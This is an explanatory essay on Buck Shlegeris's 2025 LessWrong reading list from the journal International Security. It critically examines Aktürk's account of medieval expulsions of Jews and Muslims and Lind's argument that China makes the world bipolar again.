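# Buck Shlegeris's 2025 reading list from the journal International Security

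## What the post recommends and what it leaves out

On 31 January 2025, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris published a short post, *Some articles in "International Security" that I enjoyed*, on LessWrong, a forum mostly about reasoning and artificial intelligence. He recommends three articles from *International Security*, an American academic journal about war, power and relations between states. They are about the destruction of Jewish and Muslim communities in medieval Western Europe, the number of dominant powers in today's world, and the belief that American politicians once agreed about foreign policy.

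Shlegeris is chief executive of Redwood Research, according to the profile *Buck Shlegeris* from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers where he is a mentor. Redwood Research describes itself as a Berkeley nonprofit that investigates the risks of powerful AI and ways to reduce them. He has worked there since mid-2021 and was previously at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an older AI safety group, according to Redwood Research's biography *Buck Shlegeris*.

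Shlegeris's author page on the forum shows twenty posts between June 2024 and the end of January 2025, several of them written with colleagues, and the reading list is the only one that isn't about AI. It began when a friend told him to read *International Security* if he wanted to learn about international relations, national security and political science. International relations (IR) is the academic study of how states and other powerful bodies deal with one another. Shlegeris browsed recent issues and the journal's lists of its "most read" and "most cited" articles. He describes the three articles he recommends as a few of those he most enjoyed, so he had read others, which he does not name.

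### The journal

A Harvard research programme on science and international affairs founded *International Security* in 1976. One of the programme's first purposes was to train a new generation of arms control specialists. It later became the Belfer Center for Science and International Affairs, now part of Harvard's school of government, and its staff still edit the journal. MIT Press publishes it four times a year. The Toda Peace Institute lists Steven E. Miller as editor-in-chief, and he has been central to editing the journal for more than forty years.

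In the Belfer Center's *About International Security*, the editors define the journal's subject broadly as anything that bears directly on the system of nation-states or the sovereignty of its members, with special emphasis on the use, threat and control of force. They publish theory, history and analysis of current policy for scientists, industrialists, military officers, officials and interested members of the public as well as scholars.

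Some evidence suggests that such people do read it. Sean Lynn-Jones, who worked on the journal from 1987 to 2018 and edited it for most of that time, describes a reader survey from the summer of 1991 in his essay *Scholarly Research & Policy Relevance*. Many or most of those who replied were members of the public with a strong interest in international politics, including retired officers and officials, rather than prominent scholars. Lynn-Jones is careful about this result, which he gives from memory, and the replies came only from readers who took the trouble to tear out a form and post it. There has been no comparable survey since. Still, a computer scientist who reads the journal out of curiosity is probably closer to its usual reader than he might think.

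Lynn-Jones places *International Security* between scholarly journals and policy magazines. Scholarly journals such as *International Organization* and *World Politics* send manuscripts to outside experts for review and cover all of IR, but they usually recommend little to governments. *Foreign Affairs* and *Foreign Policy* deal with policy, have no such review and have moved towards a general audience. *International Security* combines the academic apparatus with an interest in what governments should do. Lynn-Jones is a former editor of the journal, which is a reason to be sceptical of his praise, but he can cite a 2020 survey of the field's journals in which four outside scholars found that it publishes more articles with explicit policy recommendations than any other.

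Shlegeris says that officials rarely, if ever, read an article in the journal and promptly adopt its advice. He thinks they are more likely to have absorbed its ideas years earlier, as students. He adds that some authors publish in the journal partly to advertise themselves for government posts.

### Three articles from 2024

Shlegeris gives the articles' titles but not their authors or dates. "Not So Innocent", by Şener Aktürk, appeared in the Spring 2024 issue. Aktürk argues that the Catholic Church's struggle for power over Europe's kings was the main cause of the removal of Jews and Muslims from Western Europe between the eleventh and sixteenth centuries. The other two articles appeared in the Fall 2024 issue. In "Back to Bipolarity", Jennifer Lind argues that China now meets the standard historians use to identify the dominant powers of the past, so the world again has two dominant powers.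 In "The Myth of a Bipartisan Golden Age for U.S. Foreign Policy", Jeffrey Friedman argues that the two American parties still share the basic aims they shared in the early Cold War, and that they disagree mostly about aims added since then.

All three articles were therefore less than a year old when Shlegeris recommended them. The journal, a quarterly founded in 1976, had published nearly two hundred issues by then, and his choices come from two of them. He had looked at the "most cited" list, which would ordinarily favour older work, but the post includes none. His list is a sample of recent articles that he enjoyed, so readers who want the work that shaped the field over the past half-century will need another source.

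The three articles are also at the edge of what the journal has traditionally covered. None is mainly about deterrence (preventing an attack by threatening a costly response), nuclear strategy or arms races. Lind counts soldiers and military budgets to measure how powerful a state is. Friedman writes about agreement between parties within one country. Aktürk's article is the furthest from a current policy question, although its subject, a contest between popes and kings over who rules whom, fits comfortably within the editors' definition, which mentions sovereignty. The journal has been widening its range on purpose. In *A Message from the Executive Editor of International Security*, on the blog Duck of Minerva, the editor promised to keep the focus on security while welcoming more variety in subject and approach.

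The reasons Shlegeris gives for the list are that a friend suggested the journal, he wanted to learn about the field, and he liked what he found. He does not mention AI anywhere in the post, though a reader who knows his job and other work could easily assume that he meant the list as preparation for thinking about rivalry between countries over AI.

Shlegeris also says little about how other scholars received the three arguments. He says he infers "a lot of contention" among IR scholars over Lind's argument, which suggests that he knew the dispute mainly through her side of it. He reports each author's conclusions without testing them against the replies. He gives most of the space to Aktürk, including some personal reflections, and for Friedman he mostly reuses the article's abstract.

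### Great powers and polarity

In international relations (IR), a great power is a state strong enough to compete seriously with the strongest state of its time. It need not be that state's equal, so people can disagree about how far behind a country can fall before it stops counting as a great power.

Polarity is the number of dominant powers in the world. A world with one is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. Scholars routinely describe the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union were dominant, as bipolar. Europe before the First World War, with its half-dozen rival powers, is the standard example of multipolarity. The usual example of unipolarity is the period after the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 and left the United States without a rival of similar strength.

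The number of dominant powers, or poles, matters to IR scholars because they expect it to change how governments behave. When there are only two, each knows which rival to watch, and no ally is strong enough to upset the balance by changing sides. With five powers of similar strength, one change of partner can leave a country badly outmatched, so governments put great effort into alliances and have more chances to misjudge who will fight beside whom. When a single power dominates, the others have to choose between seeking its protection and trying to unite against it. Scholars have argued for decades about which arrangement produces the fewest wars, and applying any answer to the present requires first deciding how many poles there are.

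These terms matter most in Lind's article. Friedman writes about politics inside one great power. In Aktürk's account, the Church is the decisive actor, so a definition of IR must include powerful bodies other than states.

### What Shlegeris took from the reading

One of the two general gains Shlegeris reports is a clearer picture of how IR academics think, "especially the core power dynamics that they think shape international relations". He claims to understand the scholars better, not that they are right, and he qualifies even that claim with "I think".

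Shlegeris was also pleasantly surprised by the genre. He found the articles "amusingly similar to LessWrong posts": essays by well-informed people with neat ideas for empirical studies that would shed light on a shared argument. He knows LessWrong well, and in *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, a conversation with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt, he recalls reading it as a child in about 2010. The journal also describes its articles as "lucid, well-documented essays" in a blurb reproduced by the Universidad Europea library.

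The journal's articles resemble good blog posts much more in the finished text than in how they are produced. A LessWrong author can publish on the day the draft is done and get criticism afterwards, in the comments. At *International Security*, as Lynn-Jones describes his years there, an editor read every submission and sent manuscripts to outside reviewers. A short list of leading contenders was then decided on at a meeting. Authors invited to revise received written comments, and accepted articles went through further rounds of improvement. The whole process could take a year or more.

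That process probably also explains why Shlegeris found the journal "way easier to read" than many academic journals he had tried. Clear writing costs money, which the Belfer Center provides from an endowment that began with the Ford Foundation. The journal's editor has generally had no teaching duties, and it employs a manuscript editor to work with authors on clarity and organisation. Lynn-Jones also notes that two other respected journals in the area, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* and the *Journal of Peace Research*, emphasise quantitative research, which tends to be harder for outsiders to read.

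But some of the effect must come from selection. Shlegeris started partly from lists of widely read or cited articles, then recommended the ones he liked best. He does not name the journals he found harder. His remark is weak evidence about the average article in *International Security*, though it is good evidence that an intelligent newcomer can enjoy parts of the journal.

### Reception on LessWrong

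The post drew modest attention at first, with 62 points and three comments at an early count, compared with 124 points for a post about AI that Shlegeris had published three days before. LessWrong's moderators then curated it on 16 February 2025, selecting it for promotion to the forum's wider readership.

The moderator who wrote the curation notice praised the articles as interesting in themselves and thanked Shlegeris for bringing in ideas from elsewhere. The notice's main theme is "the neglected virtue of scholarship", a phrase from the title of a 2011 post on the forum in which Luke Muehlhauser urged members to find out what academics had already established before working a subject out for themselves. The moderator thought the virtue was still neglected and could see why, since many fields contain a lot of poor work, especially outside the hard sciences. But the moderator was willing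 to bet that a fair amount was worth reading, and valued Shlegeris's post for pointing to a field where this seemed true.

Readers argued about whether China counts as a second pole, discussing nuclear arsenals at some length, and suggested further reading. One linked to two publications from the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, on what the world might look like in 2035.

The only mention of AI came from a reader who argued that people with power do harm more out of bias than selfishness. This reader thought businesspeople and dictators alike come to believe that whatever keeps them in place is good for everybody, and gave several examples, including AI labs that are "spending everything to race ahead and forgetting about safety". Another reader suspected that the wish to stay in power comes first and the belief follows. This reader added that dictators may also be unable to leave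 safely, because they have committed too many crimes and their friends depend on the crimes continuing. The first reader replied that the dictators who allowed democracy had mostly escaped punishment, and could think of only one exception, Chun Doo-hwan of South Korea, who later received a pardon.

Both sides argued from anecdotes, although the moderators had just promoted the post for its scholarship. A third reader suggested a scholarly source, *The Dictator's Handbook*, in which the political scientists Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue that rulers stay in power by rewarding the few supporters they cannot do without.

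## Why medieval Western Europe destroyed its Jewish and Muslim communities: Aktürk's explanation

In about 1100, Muslims may have made up 80 per cent of the population of what is now Spain and about half of Sicily's. England had some 15,000 Jews before 1290, and France about 100,000 before 1306. By 1526 no openly Jewish or Muslim community remained in England, France, Portugal or Spain, and the Muslims of Hungary and Italy were gone too. Aktürk, a professor of international relations at Koç University in Istanbul, gathered these estimates for "Not So Innocent". He calls the disappearance of these communities ethnoreligious cleansing, meaning the removal of a religious or ethnic community from a territory by expulsion, massacre or forced conversion.

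Aktürk is puzzled that kings went along with the destruction of these communities. Jews lent them money and Muslims fought for them as mercenaries. The law classed both groups as "serfs of the royal chamber", which made them the king's property, so a king who expelled them lost revenue. The usual theories of ethnic cleansing don't explain this well. Scholars mostly treat it as a modern practice that grew out of nationalism and democracy, and they expect a government to attack a minority it suspects of siding with a foreign enemy. But medieval Western Europe had no nation-states, and its minorities mostly sided with the king.

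### How a pope could move a king

Aktürk begins with the growing power of the papacy. In 1059 a decree gave the choice of pope to the cardinals alone, and in 1075 Pope Gregory VII claimed the right to depose emperors. Gregory and his allies also denied kings the power to appoint bishops. Over the next century and a half, popes gained powerful ways to coerce rulers. Excommunication cut a ruler off from the sacraments, and in its strongest form it allowed the pope to replace him. An interdict stopped church services for everyone in the ruler's lands. At least fifty-seven local interdicts were in force under Innocent III, pope from 1198 to 1216 and the "Innocent" of the article's title. Popes could also declare a crusade against a Christian ruler, send Dominican and Franciscan friars into his towns, or refuse to approve a royal marriage.

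Aktürk thinks the clergy had both a political and a religious motive for using such weapons against Jews and Muslims. Jews and Muslims belonged to the king, so harming them weakened the Church's main rival. They also frightened the clergy. Decades of Christian rule had converted few of them, which embarrassed a Church sure of its superiority, and priests worried that contact might lead Christians to convert to Judaism or Islam. Some churchmen concluded that people who refused Christianity lacked reason and were therefore not fully human. In 1215 the Fourth Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Innocent III, ordered Jews and Muslims to dress so that Christians could recognise them.

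The last part of Aktürk's explanation is that Western Europe was divided among many small states, with no dominant empire. A disobedient king therefore usually had a neighbour who wanted his throne, and the pope could bless an attempt to take it. A king could comply, or resist and risk losing his crown. He could also expel his minorities before anyone asked, to win the pope's favour against other kings, which Aktürk calls outbidding. In a blog post, *The West's Troubled Origins*, he lists Sicily and Occitania (now southern France) among the places where rulers resisted, and Portugal and Spain among those where they outbid one another.

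Aktürk thinks rulers outside Catholic Europe were normally strong enough to ignore the clergy. The Ottoman sultan was also the caliph, and no patriarch could set one Russian tsar against another. In the 1520s about 40 per cent of the Ottoman population was Christian.

### Lucera and England

Aktürk covers every Muslim community that had lived in Catholic Europe for more than a century by the thirteenth century. He also covers the removal of Jews from whole kingdoms (England, France, Portugal and Spain), some early regional expulsions, and the campaign against Christian heretics in Occitania. But he mostly chose the Jewish cases because an expulsion happened there, so it is hard to tell whether other places under the same clerical pressure kept their Jews. He discusses the German lands, which had hundreds of princes and towns, mainly for the massacres that crusaders carried out in the Rhineland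 in 1096.

Sicily is Aktürk's most detailed Muslim case. Christian Normans finished conquering the island from its Muslim rulers in 1091. In 1199 an imperial official, Markward von Annweiler, seized western Sicily with Muslim support. Pope Innocent III excommunicated him, placed every town he entered under interdict and declared a crusade against him as "another Saladin". The pope's allies defeated Markward and the Muslims at Monreale in July 1200.

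From the 1220s the Holy Roman Emperor Frederick II, who also ruled Sicily, deported the island's Muslims to Lucera, a town in mainland southern Italy. Pope Gregory IX asked him in 1233 to let Dominicans preach there, and raised the conversion of the Muslims again in 1236. Gregory excommunicated Frederick in 1239, and Innocent IV deposed him in 1245 on charges that included supporting Muslims. After Frederick's death the popes offered the Sicilian crown to an English prince and then to a French prince, Charles of Anjou. They also preached crusades against Frederick's son Manfred and the Muslims who fought for him. Charles defeated Manfred at Benevento in 1266. In 1300 Charles's son, Charles II, broke up Lucera, sold its people into slavery and killed those who resisted.

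Much of this fits Aktürk's theory well. The popes gave a ruler's alliance with Muslims as a reason for war, and they found a rival prince to fight it. But Frederick, the popes' great enemy, removed the Muslims from Sicily himself, and Aktürk reports no papal demand that he do so. The papal requests to Frederick that Aktürk describes were for conversion. The colony at Lucera survived for thirty-four years under the dynasty the popes had brought in, and its destruction came a generation after its last war against a papal ally.

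England is a harder case for Aktürk's explanation. The monk Thomas of Monmouth spread the story that Jews had ritually murdered a Christian boy at Norwich in 1144. In 1218, three years after the Lateran Council, England became the first country in Europe to make Jews wear a badge. Rulings in 1222, 1253 and 1275 specified its size and colour and how Jews had to display it. A statute of 1275 confined Jews to certain towns, and in 1290 Edward I expelled them all.

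The clergy were clearly involved in the murder story and the badge, but Aktürk gives no evidence that a pope or bishop asked Edward for the expulsion or threatened him over it. He also counts Magna Carta, which limited debts to Jewish lenders, as a victory for the clergy and nobles over the king, although Innocent III annulled it within weeks. He has better evidence from southern Italy, where Dominicans forcibly converted the Jews between 1290 and 1293 against a royal policy of toleration.

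### Did expulsions follow papal power?

Aktürk also tests the theory by checking when the removals happened. He rates papal power as very high from 1198 to 1308, moderate from 1309 to 1417, when popes lived at Avignon and later competed with rival popes, and high again until 1529. Almost every removal of a community from a kingdom or region falls in one of the two periods when papal power was high or very high. The one kingdom-wide exception is France's second expulsion of its Jews, in 1394. He then counts local expulsions of Jews in five countries.

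| Country | 1100–1198 | 1199–1308 (first peak) | 1309–1417 | 1418–1529 (second peak) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 0 | 26 | 0 | 0 |
| France | 9 | 72 | 64 | 27 |
| Italy | 0 | 3 | 1 | 38 |
| Portugal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 |
| Spain | 1 | 0 | 11 | 100 |
| Total | 10 | 101 | 76 | 186 |

The totals rise and fall with papal power, but England accounts for the whole difference between the first peak and the period of weaker papal power after it. Without England, the counts are 75 and 76, over periods of almost equal length. England had already expelled all its Jews by 1309, so it could hardly have added to the later count by expelling more.

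The rise after 1418 is much larger, but the table probably counts a single royal edict that covered a hundred Spanish towns as a hundred expulsions. If so, the local figures partly repeat the evidence about kingdoms. The data come from a study of weather shocks and persecution by the economists Robert Warren Anderson, Noel Johnson and Mark Koyama. Aktürk does not test whether papal power still matters after controlling for weather or any other factor, though he calls his explanation probabilistic and concedes that correlation doesn't establish causation.

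### Shlegeris's summary and the pope's own Jews

Shlegeris reports that the Church drove the persecution mostly to consolidate its power at the expense of kings. This summary gives Aktürk's political argument but leaves out the rivalry between kings, without which the pope's threats would have been much weaker. It also leaves out the clergy's religious insecurity, which Aktürk lists first among their motives in The International Security Podcast's *Clerics, Monarchs, and the Ethnoreligious Cleansing of Western Europe* (2024).

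Shlegeris also says that religious minorities usually sided with kings because they did not respect the Church's authority and did not care whether it excommunicated a king. Aktürk writes that non-Christians were "almost always allied" with local monarchs, but he explains this mainly by their legal status as royal property. The excommunication argument seems to be Shlegeris's own. It fits the Muslim crossbowmen of Lucera well, since a papal ban could not scare them into deserting Manfred. In Aktürk's evidence, Muslims fought for kings, but Jews were mostly a source of money, and English Jews had much less choice about whose side they were on.

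The claim that Jews fared better under direct papal rule is close to the article but broader. Aktürk says that the popes never expelled the Jews from the Papal States, the territory the popes ruled in central Italy, between 1059 and 1529. Some refugees from Spain and Portugal even settled there. He does not compare other kinds of persecution, such as badges or special taxes. In *How Medieval Ethnoreligious Cleansing Shaped Western Europe*, a Belfer Center interview about the article, he says that no Jewish community in Western Europe survived from the Middle Ages to the present, but the one in Rome, which was part of the Papal States, did.

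Aktürk regards the Papal States as strong confirmation of his theory. He argues that the clergy attacked Jews elsewhere because those Jews belonged to a rival, and the pope had no rival in Rome. This is a good argument for the political motive, which Shlegeris reports, but it counts against the religious motive, which he leaves out. If the clergy wanted Jews gone because they feared their influence or thought them less than human, they had the most reason to act in Rome and the fewest obstacles there.

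Other theories predict the same result. *Plague, Politics, and Pogroms*, a study of attacks on Jews in the Holy Roman Empire during the Black Death, found that communities under archbishops, bishops and free cities suffered worse violence than those under the emperor or secular princes. It attributes this to competition among several authorities for the profits of Jewish moneylending, which left Jews vulnerable in a crisis. On this view, Jews were safest where one ruler had an undisputed claim to tax them. The pope had such a claim in Rome, so his being a cleric would not explain why Jews were safer there.

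### Rival explanations

The historian R. I. Moore, in *The Formation of a Persecuting Society*, attributed the rise of persecution to a new class of educated officials. Aktürk finds this compatible with his own account, since many of these officials were clergy, but says Moore cannot explain the timing or how the Catholic clergy became so influential. But educated clerks worked for kings as well as bishops, so on Moore's view persecution could grow with either kind of government, which is a bigger difference than Aktürk's comparison suggests. Moore also includes lepers and homosexuals among the victims. Neither group was royal property, so the struggle between popes and kings doesn't obviously explain why their persecution increased in the same period.

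Moneylending is another possible explanation. Terpstra's *Expulsions from Medieval to Early Modern Europe* discusses the historian Rowan Dorin's book *No Return*, which traces a "usury-expulsion nexus" from twelfth- and thirteenth-century England and France to other parts of Europe. Dorin writes about Christian moneylenders as well as Jewish ones. Where rulers expelled both, hostility to non-Christians cannot fully explain the expulsions.

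The popes' own record also complicates Aktürk's explanation. From the twelfth century they issued and reissued a bull of protection, the *Constitutio pro Judeis*, which forbade Christians to kill Jews or baptise them by force. Innocent III reissued it in 1199. According to COJS's *Introduction*, an online history of Jewish responses to oppression, Jews appealed to the papacy after the Talmud was condemned in France, and the papacy then insisted that the books be returned with the offending passages removed. Papal protection had strict limits, and the same popes supported humiliating laws, but this does not necessarily mean they wanted Jews expelled. The clearest papal demand for expulsion that Aktürk quotes, from Clement IV to the king of Aragon, is about Muslims.

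Kings also acted on their own initiative. Ferdinand and Isabella expelled Spain's Jews in 1492, then made the expulsion of Portugal's Jews a condition of their daughter's marriage to King Manuel. Manuel himself chose to remove Portugal's Muslims because he wanted papal support for his claim to the kingdom of Fez. In the last case, Emperor Charles V got the pope's dispensation to break his guarantees to the Muslims of Aragon, who were then forced to convert in 1526. Aktürk can describe much of this as outbidding, which is plausible for Manuel. But this makes the theory hard to test, because it then covers kings who obeyed the pope, kings who resisted him and kings who acted before he asked.

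Philip IV of France is a real problem for the theory because he defied the papacy and still expelled his Jews. His agents seized Pope Boniface VIII in 1303, and three years later he expelled the Jews of France and took their property. Aktürk counts this expulsion among those from the first peak of papal power, but his case study of France is about the heretics of Occitania, and he never shows who pressed Philip to act.

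The German evidence is mixed. Doten-Snitker (2020), in *Contexts of State Violence*, describes urban expulsions as edicts of whoever ruled the territory, whether a prince, a lord or a town council. In a later study of more than 500 territories between 1385 and 1520, Doten-Snitker found that changes in theology gave expulsion new political value. This helps Aktürk's case, as does the marked increase in expulsions in the fifteenth century. But governments adopted expulsion according to their political and economic incentives.

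The theory is much better supported for the Muslims of Italy and Hungary than for the Jews of England and France. It also fits Spain less well, because many of the Muslims there in 1100 lived under Muslim rulers. In the first event in Aktürk's chronology, a crusading army massacred the Muslims of Barbastro in 1064 when it took the city from an enemy, so no Catholic king was giving up his own subjects.

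No scholar seems to have published a reply to the article so far, although Aktürk said on The International Security Podcast that he hoped for a lively debate. In 2025 he returned to the subject in a short Turkish book whose title means "The Origins of the Modern World". Its readers disagree about who was most to blame. In a wholly favourable review, *Modern Dünyanın Kökenleri*, Kepenek (2026) emphasises states that wanted security, central control and easier taxation. This nearly reverses the article's account, in which kings lose valuable subjects under pressure. In *The West's record of genocide*, Özer (2026) puts the papacy at the centre, as the article does. Özer is a politician from Turkey's governing party and uses the book to attack the West's record on human rights up to Srebrenica and Gaza, so his column does not test the medieval argument.

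### Power as shared expectation

Shlegeris values the article partly because he had a religious upbringing and a "slightly traumatic deconversion". When he reads that a pope threatened to excommunicate someone, part of him protests that the threat is fake. But he says a king has no magical powers either. People around the king expect one another to obey him, and those expectations let him set up what Shlegeris calls coordination games, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others will do. A baron has good reason to obey if he expects the other barons to obey, but loyalty becomes dangerous if he expects them to desert. David Hume made a similar point in the eighteenth century, arguing that governments rest on opinion because the governed are always stronger than their governors.

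Excommunication worked by changing these expectations. A king's subjects and neighbours could abandon or attack him with the Church's approval, and each had to guess how many others would. Even a baron who dismissed the ban had to worry about other barons acting on it. This also explains why the threat sometimes failed. Innocent IV deposed Frederick II in 1245, but enough people kept obeying Frederick that he ruled until his death five years later. The popes had more success against his son once they found a prince with an army.

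Shlegeris says he instinctively believes in states more than in religion, so medieval popes help him see power as something that emerges from people's behaviour. He does not claim that Aktürk makes this argument. The point is sound, though armies and money also matter, and a rival who has both can shift expectations more easily.

### Warsaw and the failure to imagine cruelty

The other lesson is about predicting what happens next in history, which Shlegeris says he often fails to do because part of him avoids ideas that seem "too heinously evil". He first noticed this strongly when he read about the Warsaw Uprising. In August 1944, as the Soviet army approached, the Polish resistance rose against the German occupiers. The Soviets stopped outside the city while the Germans crushed the uprising and destroyed Warsaw. Shlegeris attributes the halt to Stalin's wish to be rid of Poles who might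 later lead resistance to Soviet rule.

Historians dispute how far that motive explains the halt. Some emphasise military limits. The Red Army had just advanced hundreds of kilometres and was short of supplies, and German tanks counter-attacked east of the city as the rising began. Others point out that Stalin also refused for weeks to let Allied aircraft carrying supplies to the Poles land on Soviet airfields, which the army's exhaustion does not explain. The refusal is therefore better evidence of his motive than the halt, since the Red Army may have been unable to take Warsaw in August.

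The example supports Shlegeris's point even if the military limits were real, because a reader who never considers the cruel motive cannot weigh it against the others. He doesn't say how far to correct for the habit, and it would be easy to overcorrect. Someone who always expected the cruellest choice would have wrongly predicted that the popes would expel the Jews of Rome.

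## Whether the world is bipolar: Lind's measure of national power

Political scientists disagree about whether today's world is unipolar, bipolar or multipolar. Lind, an associate professor of government at Dartmouth College, thinks the debate makes little progress because people argue about whether China is a great power without saying how strong a great power has to be. In "Back to Bipolarity" she tries to define that threshold by measuring the great powers of the past.

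Scholars have proposed many definitions of power and agree on none, but they mostly agree about which countries were great powers at which time. So instead of defining power, Lind treats their list of great powers as correct and works out how strong those countries were.

### How the method works

The list comes from the historian Melvin Small and the political scientist J. David Singer and covers 1820 to 1990. It begins with Austria, France, Prussia, Russia and the United Kingdom. Italy joins in 1860, and Japan and the United States in 1900. Lind also picks the strongest state of each period as the leading state. This is the United Kingdom in the nineteenth century and the United States from 1900.

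For every decade, she then divides each great power's score by the leading state's. For example, she expresses France's economy in 1950 as a percentage of the American economy that year. She does this for gross domestic product (GDP, the value of what a country produces in a year), GDP per head, the two multiplied together, military spending and military personnel. This produces 76 economic observations and 92 military ones. She calls the middle half of each set the normal range and treats its lower end as the threshold for being a great power.

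A measure is useful here only if it separates great powers from other countries. Lind tests the economic measures on 969 observations that include both. GDP separates them, and so does GDP multiplied by GDP per head. GDP per head alone does not, because many small countries are rich and some great powers were poor. Soviet GDP per head never exceeded 37 per cent of the American level, yet the Soviet Union built world-class nuclear and space technology. Lind adds that a national average doesn't reflect the most advanced parts of a country, such as Beijing and Shanghai, where about 50 million people live. Both military measures also separate great powers from other countries. Middle powers' military spending was mostly between 2 and 13 per cent of the leading state's, well below the normal range for great powers.

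Some of this success was probably inevitable, because historians must have had armies and economies in mind when they decided which countries were great powers. The test shows that Lind's measures summarise scholars' judgement well, which is all she claims when she calls them proxies.

### China's scores

The table gives each figure as a percentage of the leading state's. China's figures are percentages of the United States' and are for about 2023.

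| Measure | Normal range | Median | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| Composite ratio | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

The personnel figures are high because Britain and the United States, as leading states, kept smaller armies than most of their rivals.

The composite ratio is GDP times GDP per head, divided by the same product for the leading state. It is meant to correct for poverty. A huge population living near subsistence can produce a large GDP and consume almost all of it, leaving little for weapons or research. China's GDP is 130 per cent of America's and its GDP per head about 28 per cent, so its composite ratio is 1.30 × 0.28, or about 36 per cent. (Lind prints the 130 and the 36, which together imply the 28. China has roughly four times as many people as the United States, which would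 suggest a figure slightly above 30, but the difference is too small to matter.)

Because GDP enters the calculation twice, the composite ratio is sensitive to errors in it. If China's true GDP were a fifth smaller, its ratio would fall from 36 to 23 per cent, which is within the normal range. The choice of prices matters even more. Lind's GDP figures adjust for China's generally lower prices. At market exchange rates, China's GDP was about two-thirds of America's in 2023, which gives a composite ratio of roughly 10 per cent, below the median for past great powers. Lind has a good reason to adjust, since the historical data are adjusted in the same way. China passes the economic threshold with or without the adjustment, but the claim that it is far stronger than a normal great power depends partly on it.

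By contrast, Lind's measure understates China's military spending, because she uses market exchange rates although Chinese soldiers' pay goes much further than the same amount would in America. She cites an estimate that adjusting for this would add "well over $100 billion" to China's budget, which would raise its ratio above 40 per cent.

Buck Shlegeris writes that by these measures China is more powerful than typical great powers other than the leading state. This is true of the economic measures, but on both military measures China is within the normal range and below the median. The typical great power of the past spent more on its military and had a larger army, relative to the leading state of its day. Lind describes China as "either within or well past" the normal range.

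### Why two poles and not six

The list has six great powers for 1950 to 1990: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, Germany and China. But scholars call that period bipolar, so being a great power can't be enough to make a country a pole, and Lind needs a further test. She takes it from earlier writers, including Hans Morgenthau, who called the United States and the Soviet Union superpowers because they were the strongest states in the world and far ahead of the next strongest. She argues that the United States and China are in that position now.

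Lind does not say how large the gap has to be. She relies largely on a different test, which is whether a country reaches the threshold on all four measures, and only China and the United States do. In Kot's interview *Jennifer Lind* (2025), she applies the same idea to the Cold War, when only the United States and the Soviet Union had both the economic strength and the military power. Britain, France and West Germany had the economic strength but did not turn their wealth into great military power, while China had the military power but was extremely weak economically.

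This gives the right answer for the Cold War, but it fits badly with the rest of the method. Lind built her test of great-power status by assuming that Britain, France, West Germany and China were great powers, yet all four fail it. They also supply up to 20 of her 92 observations of military spending, and Lind herself describes the three European countries as militarily weak. Leaving the four out would raise the bottom of the range, and China's 32 per cent is not far above the present threshold of 23. Lind acknowledges that scholars disagree about the list after 1950, but she does not report the range without the disputed countries.

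The word "threshold" also overstates the statistics behind it. The normal range is the middle half of acknowledged great powers' past scores, so a quarter of those scores necessarily fall below it. China was on the list of great powers in 1990, when it scored 2 per cent on the composite ratio, against a threshold of 8. A low score makes a country unusual for a great power, but Lind is too quick to treat it as disqualifying.

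Lind's comparison with the Soviet Union does not depend on the threshold. She argues that if the Soviet Union was a superpower, then China is one too, because it is stronger than the Soviet Union was on almost every measure. In *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, she gives the Soviet Union's peak composite ratio as 16 per cent and its GDP as 44 per cent of America's. China scores far higher on both. It trails the Soviet Union only in military spending, where the Soviets matched the United States.

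The journal article gives peak Soviet GDP as 44 per cent near the beginning and 37 per cent later. The second figure looks like a slip, because Lind elsewhere gives 37 per cent as the peak for Soviet GDP per head, and multiplying 44 per cent by 37 per cent gives the composite ratio of 16 per cent.

The larger difficulty is that a high composite ratio does not make a country a superpower. Lind reports that Japan scored 32 per cent in 1980, twice the Soviet peak, yet hardly anyone considered Japan a superpower. Japan lacked military strength, which is also where China is weakest compared with the Soviet Union. Lind answers that the Soviets spent a ruinous 12 to 14 per cent of GDP on defence while China spends about 2 per cent, so China could spend much more. That is a fair point about the future, but Japan and Germany could also spend more, and Lind doesn't count them as great powers because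 they haven't.

### The case that there is still one pole

Scholars do disagree about this, as Shlegeris inferred. In its 2025 report, the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on security policy, noted that there was no agreement on how many poles there are or how strong a country must be to count as one.

Michael Beckley, a political scientist who recommends the composite measure, used it to conclude that China "lags far behind the United States". Lind updates his 2011 data, finds that China has 36 per cent of the US score, and draws nearly the opposite conclusion. She compares China with the median great power of the past, which had only 15 per cent of the leader's score. Beckley's comparison with the United States is the better guide to who would have the advantage in a long contest, but Lind's is better for judging whether a serious contest is possible, because much weaker countries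 than China have sustained one for decades.

In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar and is not about to become either. They place the United States comfortably above China and very far above everyone else. They also see little sign of balancing, the process in which states arm themselves and form alliances against the strongest power. Their disagreement with Lind is friendly. Brooks is her colleague at Dartmouth, and she thanks both men for their comments on her article.

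Defenders of unipolarity often say that a superpower needs global military reach, dominance of its own region and a large network of allies, all of which China lacks. Lind replies that the Soviet Union did not have global reach either. It could not have contested the air over the Mediterranean or beaten the American surface fleet in the Atlantic, so it competed elsewhere through ideology, propaganda and aid to friendly governments. This is a good answer about reach, since anyone who requires global reach would have to call the Cold War unipolar. But it is a poor answer about allies and regional dominance, because the Soviet Union controlled most of Eastern Europe and led a military alliance there, and China has nothing comparable in Asia.

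Other sceptics think China's best years are over, pointing to its ageing population, property crisis and heavily indebted local governments. In *The Multipolar Mirage*, Lind replies that fast-growing economies always slow down at about China's level of income, as happened in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. She thinks what matters is whether China can settle into growth of 1 or 2 per cent a year. Past great powers often competed despite having only a quarter or a third of the leader's GDP, so China could grow slowly for a long time and still be a great power.

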